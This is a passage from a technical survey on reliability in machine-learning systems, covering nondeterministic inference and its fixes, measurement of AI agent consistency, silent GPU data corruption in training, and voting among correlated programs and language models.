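Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of rounding changing a model's choice between two closely matched words. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts in probability in four models. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, much smaller near 0 or 1, and about the same size in every model. Fu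 and colleagues infer that some models vary more than others because their probabilities fall in the middle range more often or because they write longer answers.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server that batched them, to see how far the effect of one changed word spreads. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

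### 1,000 requests, 80 answers

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

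Both birthplaces are correct, so this experiment doesn't show how often the variation matters. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models, set to always output the most probable token, in twelve set-ups that differed only in batch size and in the type and number of graphics chips. The models ran in bfloat16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. One model, which reasons at length before answering, produced differing texts across the set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point. On a harder test the standard deviation was 9 points. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, but a difference of 9 points could easily reverse a comparison between two models.

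Actions seem to vary less than text, probably because they take fewer tokens to specify. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with ordinary batching and found that only 53% of pairs of generated texts matched when the other requests in the batch changed. In a separate test where the models had to call software functions, the same change altered the call for 2 of 188 requests. That rate, about 1%, would still affect many calls in a system that makes thousands a day.

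### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's first trial, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the method within weeks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining slowdown in SGLang at about 34%.

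Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large batches. In *CoRun*, Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM, a similar program, on much larger models. But the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead when generating text as negligible. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from kernels that are not yet fully optimized. vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek all now have deterministic modes in their production software, according to *Vosti* (2026), which adds a formally verified version.

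LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server generates a few dozen tokens normally, then recomputes them together in a batch of fixed size. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for SGLang in its ordinary mode and 415 in its deterministic mode.

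The advantage disappears when every request needs a repeatable answer. In tests for *CoRun*, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in this case. It discarded 18% of its tokens on a small model and 45% on a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks. In such a model, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used.

The order of addition also stays the same if the server never changes the shape of the batch. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant kernels on busy servers, but the padding wastes computation when few people are using the service. BlockLock lets prompts share a batch but fixes the batch's dimensions. Qi and colleagues found that it added only 0.5% to 0.8% more delay than ordinary batching in PyTorch,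 a general machine-learning library. Both methods guarantee repeatable results only for a fixed combination of hardware, software and settings, so a new chip can still change the answers.

Higher-precision arithmetic makes results more consistent when the hardware changes, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the share of mathematics problems with differing answers fell from over 90% to 2.2%. This doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and fewer than 3.4% of the problems had differing answers.

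Repeatability is worth the overhead when engineers need to reproduce a bug, compare two models fairly or replay a calculation to find a faulty chip, but it does not improve accuracy.

Fixing the random numbers doesn't guarantee that an agent will repeat its actions, because its next step also depends on web pages, databases, the time of day and the replies it gets from people. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixed random numbers can't keep a web page from changing or a tool from timing out. They describe a customer-service agent that handles the same message differently on different runs. It may ask a question, look up the account or pass the case to a person, and each choice changes the information it has for the next step.

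### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, measures how much agents' results vary. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), an agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

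Each agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero where users can set it, but the reasoning models don't allow this, so ordinary random sampling may explain some of their inconsistency. The researchers then varied the conditions:

- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitated real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Tool faults:** Each call to a tool had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault such as a timeout or a server error.
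- **Data formats:** Tools returned the same information with renamed fields or with dates and times written differently.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the run records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

### Measuring consistency

If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

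(2p − 1)²

Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that solve the task, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. A task solved in four of five runs has a p of 0.8 and scores 0.36, while a task solved in three of five scores only 0.04. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The score is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25. An agent that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1, because the formula measures consistency separately from success.

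Two other common measures combine them. One, known as pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each try:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
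| Success at least once in five tries | 60% | 99% |
| Success in all five tries | 60% | 8% |

Agent B is better if a checker can identify the successful try, as Lean can with mathematical proofs. If every try takes effect, as when an agent issues refunds, it matters more that every try succeeds. Agent A is also easier to manage, because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

Five runs per task are too few to measure consistency precisely. Chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, so Agent B's measured score would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. The study's consistency scores are therefore probably a little too high.

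### What the reliability study found

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over about two years of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The improvement in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their running time and cost varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their approach varies more between runs.

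The robustness scores divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy. For example, an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed data formats, but their scores for rephrased requests varied widely. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when requests were rephrased. On GAIA, several became much less accurate, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search. The newest models generally did somewhat better.

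The contrast between tool faults and rephrasing is less striking than it looks, because the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the chance that a call fails outright is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. The rephrasing test may have been too harsh. GPT-4o was told to preserve all the information in each request, but if it dropped a detail, any resulting failure counted against the agent. Cho and colleagues found that such rephrasing errors caused many of the false positives in metamorphic testing.

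Predictability here means how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, or whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

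Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### The limits of the study and the main objection to it

The study used two benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what agents do. One of them, τ-bench, has 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. The researchers used one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might give different results. They acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that the language model judging safety can be unreliable. Testing at temperature zero may make agents look more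 consistent than they are in products that use a higher temperature. The newest models tested came out in April and May 2026, so the scores don't describe later models.

A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability are redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the measures are redundant only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same score can behave as differently as agents A and B.

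Measuring outcome consistency separately from accuracy is useful, but it adds much less when accuracy is high. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, while at 95% it can't be lower than 0.81. Robustness still needs its own measurement at high accuracy, because high accuracy on a benchmark's original wording doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy when users phrase their requests differently.

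More consistency isn't always better. Someone who asks for ideas several times probably wants different ones, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may weight the measures to suit the task.

### Deterministic but still unpredictable

Suppose an airline installs batch-invariant kernels, fixes the random numbers and freezes its database. The message "cancel my flight" now gets the same response every time, but "pls cancel flight" may consistently get a different one. The system is deterministic, but its response to a new wording is still unpredictable. When two tokens are nearly tied, an extra comma can change which one the model picks, just as a change in batch size did before.

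Sending the same request 3,000 times to a deterministic system counts as only one trial under the rule of three, so the tester has to vary the requests as customers do.

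## Hardware faults: injected errors compared with production records

If two runs of a fully deterministic calculation give different results, something is faulty, and it may well be a chip. Few chips give wrong results without warning, but companies train language models on tens of thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) for months at a time, so even rare defects turn up regularly. Some researchers study these faults by deliberately corrupting calculations on healthy or simulated chips, while others examine chips that produced errors in service. Their findings differ enough to affect which protections are worth using.

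### How a flipped bit becomes a wrong answer

A number in the bfloat16 format has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent bits form a whole number E, and the value is

±2^(E − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Exponent bit j, counting from 0 to 7, contributes 2^j to E. Flipping it from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the value by 2^(2^j). The smallest factor is 2^1 = 2, and the largest is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Flipping the bit from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. The number 0.2 has the exponent bits 01111100, and single flips change it as follows:

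| Bit flipped | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.199 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.14 |
| Sign | −0.2 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 0.4 |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | 1.1 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 6.8 × 10^37 |

Suppose the supermarket scale adds up hundreds of terms to get its score for "lime", and one of them is 0.2. If the highest exponent bit flips, this term becomes larger than all the others combined, and the scale identifies any fruit as a lime. An error that instead shrinks the term to almost nothing lowers the total by only 0.2, so the answer probably stays the same. Flipping the same bit in a number from 1 up to 2 gives infinity or NaN ("not a number"), and NaN spreads to every later sum that includes it.

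Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, observed the jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37 in a running language model, where the number was in a 32-bit format with the same eight exponent bits. They flipped random bits in the instructions that a GPU carried out for six small models. On average, one flip changed the output or stopped the program in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in up to about 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the lowest bits. In 11% of the silent corruptions they traced, the flip had changed a memory address, so the GPU stored a correct value in the wrong place. All these figures come from runs with injected flips, so they don't measure how often flips occur.

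### Crashes, detected errors and silent corruption

A hardware fault can make a program crash, for instance by making it access memory it isn't allowed to use. The hardware or software may also detect an error that it can't repair and stop the program. In silent data corruption, the program keeps running with a wrong value.

A hardware fault can cause a crash that looks like a programming mistake. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which a GPU miscalculated how to divide up some data. The program stopped only later, at a correct line of code, with a message that two blocks of data had different sizes. Engineers can spend days or weeks searching the code for such a mistake.

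Faults can also be transient or persistent. After a transient fault, such as a bit flip from a cosmic ray, repeating the calculation gives the right answer. A damaged circuit is a persistent fault, but it may cause errors only occasionally. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model 50 times on a defective GPU with identical settings, and only one run went visibly wrong. One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that a chip is healthy. By the rule of three, it takes about 150 clean runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that shows up in 1 run in 50.

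### The protections

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual version corrects one flipped bit and detects two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that it can miss three or more flips and does not protect against errors in calculation. If a GPU multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory computes check bits for the wrong product and detects no error.

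Checksums can catch some of these errors. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and algorithm-based fault tolerance checks the result with a second, much shorter calculation. Take these two matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of AB. If a fault changes the 50 in AB to 54, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. The same check on the columns gives 76 instead of 72 for the second column. The error must be where that row and column cross, and the program can correct it by subtracting 4. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the product takes n³ multiplications and the row check only n², so the check adds little computation when the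 matrices are large.

Because of rounding, the two sums rarely match exactly, so the program has to tolerate small differences, and any error below the tolerance goes undetected. Rounding in bfloat16 is so coarse that it can hide quite large errors. Checksums also work only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication, which leaves other parts of the network unprotected.

Limiting the range of values is a simpler protection. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, and many developers scale this gradient down whenever its size exceeds a limit. When Altenbernd and colleagues removed this limit, a single corrupted gradient permanently stopped the model from learning. With the limit in place, training continued, though some corrupted gradients still raised the loss for a while. An infinite gradient makes the scaling factor zero, which wipes out that step's gradient,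 so in a job that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could waste a step's work on all of them.

Developers can also run a calculation twice and compare the results, or three times and take a majority vote, but this doubles or triples the amount of computation. Repeating the calculation on the same chip can detect a fault that comes and goes, but it misses a defect that gives the same wrong value both times. Detecting that kind of defect requires doing the second run on another chip.

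Finally, developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can go back to one after an error. This helps only if they notice the error while they still have a checkpoint from before it.

### What injected faults do to training

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in a GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss. Faults did far more damage during the calculation of gradients than during the calculation of the model's predictions.

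Their detector looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. In the main test, they injected a fault about once every 100 steps and kept it active for one to five steps. This raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, which set training back by about 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating the flagged steps brought the loss back to 3.50, and the two larger models recovered equally well. Detection slowed training by about 1%. But the researchers had chosen bit flips with pronounced effects, and they turned the fault off while the step was repeated, whereas a damaged chip might produce the same error again.

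*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared faults in different parts of a language model. Among faults in the prediction stage, those in the queries and keys, which the model compares to determine how much each word should draw on the others, did the most lasting damage. These faults barely changed the loss at first, so a developer watching the loss would probably miss them. Faults in most other parts caused larger jumps in the loss that soon faded.

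TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other parts of the prediction stage, it checks whether one GPU's numbers grow much more than the other GPUs' numbers. It protects gradients by multiplying them by 2^15 and dividing by the same factor before updating the weights. For example, a gradient of 2^−30 has the exponent bits 01100001, and flipping bit 4 makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the bits are 01110000, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which usually does much less harm.

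The researchers tested TrainSDC on two models with about a billion weights or fewer, injecting faults at almost every step. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down completely, but with TrainSDC the final loss was within 0.001 of its normal value. The overhead was 1.65% for one model and 6.76% for the other. TrainSDC caught every fault in the queries and keys, but only 71% of all faults in the prediction stage for one model and 63% for the other. When each fault corrupted ten values, those rates fell to 43% and 41%. Most of the missed small faults were apparently harmless, since scaling the gradients was enough to remove at least 95% of the damage to the final loss.

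Xia and colleagues also tested their own version of the Berlin detector. It slowed training by 11% to 12% and removed only about 40% of the damage when each fault corrupted ten values. The test used different faults from the Berlin study, and researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Even so, the Berlin study's 1% overhead and full recovery may not carry over to other settings.

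In both studies, the researchers chose which bits to flip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated a damaged circuit to find out what errors it produces. The simulations modelled a reduced version of a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. Each one fixed a single point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 and ran a small program. Together they took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values in total.

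About 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers and only 1% were infinity or NaN. Fewer than 40% of the nonzero ordinary numbers differed from the correct value by a single bit, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. The errors also formed regular patterns in memory, because one damaged circuit handles many values. Injecting random single-bit flips therefore imitates a damaged GPU poorly. The share of zeros may be too high, because the simulated memory started out full of zeros. Any calculation that the fault prevented left a zero, whereas in a real job it might leave old data.

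### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Their temperature, clock speed, memory error counts and other standard warning signs were no different from those of healthy GPUs. Some made mistakes only in certain operations or with numbers in a certain range. One GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, so later calculations could easily hide them. Some GPUs made an error every time the engineers replayed a calculation, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

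Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the confirmed cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% by six months and 40% after around a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them increasingly often. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The percentages are based on at most 40 GPUs, so the exact timing is uncertain, but they are good evidence that testing a chip only when it is new isn't enough.

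ByteDance built SDCHunter to find such chips by repeating the calculation that went wrong. When a job crashes strangely or its loss jumps, SDCHunter goes back to a checkpoint, splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that groups of GPUs pass to each other. A mismatch identifies the suspect group, and the job resumes without it within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy one, comparing them layer by layer until it finds the first difference and the GPU responsible. Finding the GPU this way takes less than another hour, whereas it used to take engineers days.

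The method works only if healthy GPUs give identical results, so ByteDance makes all its training deterministic. Doing so changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, far less than the slowdowns other researchers measured when they made text generation deterministic. The fingerprints add less than 4% to the time per step.

ByteDance credits SDCHunter with resolving 40 incidents, though the paper also gives 40 as the number of defective GPUs. Standard synthetic tests run artificial calculations designed to expose faults. The best of them found 37.5% of the defective GPUs, and two others found 30% and 20%. SDCHunter found 100%, but the comparison included only confirmed defects, so a GPU that SDCHunter missed would probably not have been counted. SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults that the researchers injected.

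### AEGIS and the frequency of silent errors

SDCHunter runs only after something looks wrong, whereas AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues built with ByteDance, checks calculations throughout training. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions. It also calculates matrix checksums before the GPU rounds its results to bfloat16. In an injection test, these checksums detected 98% of errors about as large as the normal rounding differences. Checksums calculated after rounding matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

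Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. All 18 came from faults that engineers could reproduce on the same chip, though sometimes only after days. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't cover. The total number of missed errors is unknown.

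This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Other companies' figures are similar. Ma, Pei and colleagues note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini. Llama 3 used up to 16,000 GPUs, so Meta's rate was about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta counted only errors that interrupted the job.

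Lei and colleagues also ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known defects. The tests took hours and identified two of the machines, while AEGIS identified all eight. But these machines had passed similar tests before entering service, and those tests had already screened out the easily detected defects. An earlier ByteDance study put the tests' success rate at about 70%. Standard tests are therefore still useful for screening new chips, but they can't show that a chip is free of defects.

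### Fleet screening at Meta and faulty machines at Amazon

Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. It tests its machines repeatedly with two programs. Fleetscanner runs tests during maintenance and covers every machine in 45 to 60 days, while Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside normal work and covers all the machines within days. A third program, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processors on which programs fail unusually often, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. On ByteDance's GPUs, however, the same approach found only 17.5% of the defects, probably because most of the errors didn't make a program fail.

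Ma and colleagues, from Harvard University and Amazon, trained models on 15 machines that had failed Amazon's checks and compared every result with that of a healthy machine. In training from scratch, the loss looked normal on all 15 machines, although the models' weights drifted away from the correct ones. The largest gradient error was 5.1% of the gradient's size.

They also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further for a particular task. On most of the machines, the errors made no more difference than shuffling the training data would have. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading test, and the resulting model got 0% of the answers right, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine. Silent corruption seems to usually do little harm but occasionally ruin the model, so the average harm would be a poor guide to the risk.

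Measuring the errors sometimes made them rarer. In one experiment, one of Amazon's machines produced wrong gradients at every step, but it produced hardly any errors when the researchers paused within each step to compare results. Zheng and colleagues saw error rates fall on two GPUs when they added detailed monitoring. The pauses probably reduce the load on the chip or change its timing. A diagnostic test that loads the chip less heavily than real work may miss a defect for the same reason.

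### Which protections have support from both

The table compares how the main methods of detection did against injected faults and against defective hardware.

| Method | Injected faults | Defective hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for infinity and NaN | These made up 1% of wrong values (Tung and colleagues) | 3 of 18 incidents caused any visible failure (Lei and colleagues) |
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradient | Caught 16% to 17% (Zheng and colleagues) | Caught 25% (Zheng and colleagues) |
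| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | Caught 33% (Zheng and colleagues) | Caught 50% (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Matrix checksums | Caught 98% of errors the size of normal rounding differences (Lei and colleagues) | Flagged almost nothing on 14 of 15 machines (Ma and colleagues); with related warnings, found 6 of 18 incidents (Lei and colleagues) |
| Calculating twice on the same chip | Caught all faults in queries and keys (Xia and colleagues) | Found 12 of 18 incidents (Lei and colleagues) |
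| Replaying the exact workload on several chips | Caught 91% (Zheng and colleagues) | Caught all confirmed defects (Zheng and colleagues) |

Injected errors and production records both support repeating real calculations and comparing the results exactly. Both also indicate that watching the loss, or waiting for infinity and NaN, misses most faults. The evidence on checksums is mixed. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults in Amazon's machines may have been outside the matrix circuits. Ma and colleagues also used a fixed theoretical tolerance, whereas AEGIS adjusts its tolerance during training and repeats suspicious calculations. Checksums seem worth including, but not as the only check.

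The two kinds of evidence differ most on recovery. The Berlin study and TrainSDC repeated a step with the fault turned off, which is realistic for a one-off bit flip caused by a cosmic ray. The faults ByteDance found were persistent, depended on the data and often got worse with age. Replay is biased towards such faults because engineers can't reproduce a one-off flip. But AEGIS can detect one-off flips by comparing two calculations, and all the incidents it found came from persistent faults. Repeating a step on the same GPU may rescue that step, but the GPU will probably fail again. The production record supports removing the GPU and restarting from a sound checkpoint on healthy machines.

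Nearly all the production evidence comes from training. A model in use can also run on a defective chip, and Meta warns that a single persistent fault could affect thousands of users. Errors during use are harder to study because a wrong answer caused by a defective chip may look just like an ordinary mistake by the model.

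## Experiments on run-time protection: redundancy, monitors and abstention

Testing, proof and hardware checks all miss some faults, so engineers also try to stop the rest from causing failures while the system runs. The system can compare several answers, decline to answer, hand control to a simpler system or ask a person. Such a safeguard helps only if it is right when the system is wrong, and experiments have found that the two are often wrong at the same time.

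### Voting and shared causes

If three components each fail on 10% of inputs, and they fail independently, at least two of them fail with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A majority vote therefore cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. But suppose half of each component's failures come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous specification, that strikes all three at once. That cause alone defeats the vote 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each component fails with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and two or more fail together about 0.8% of the time. The total is

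0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

The vote now fails 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as the simple calculation predicts. Adding more components doesn't help much, because the shared cause still makes the vote fail 5% of the time.

### Separately written programs

N-version programming runs several separately written programs and takes a vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Twenty-three versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many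 as independence would predict, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their reply to supporters of the method, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, likewise describes the experiment as a test of statistical independence.

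*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
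| Number expected under independence | About 126 | About 115 |

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake, which agents from different companies made in all three languages. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They call this the strongest evidence yet that the method is useful. However, one program, which failed 10,469 times, caused more than half of the single-program failures. Discarding it would have cut the average to 173 without voting, and by the rule of three, about 300 more random tests would probably have exposed it. Voting protects well against one bad program, but not against a mistake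 that two of the three share.

The effect seen in missile software also appears in code written by language models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

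### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may well overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

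Shared errors limit what a panel of models can achieve. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the votes of nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

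No vote can produce the right answer if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one pool failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Calculations based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so a low correlation between pairs is weak evidence that a large panel is safe. However, the count of 17 is small, and errors in the answer key could account for some of it.

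A common precaution is to have a model from a different family check the answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each err 10% of the time, they err together 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 4.2% if the errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% if the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method,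 it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is therefore likely to help more than one from another company.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on at least one task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

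The researchers made each move a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. For every move, the software kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong answers are the same, the wrong move wins with probability

e³ / [e³ + (1 − e)³]

For e = 0.001, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

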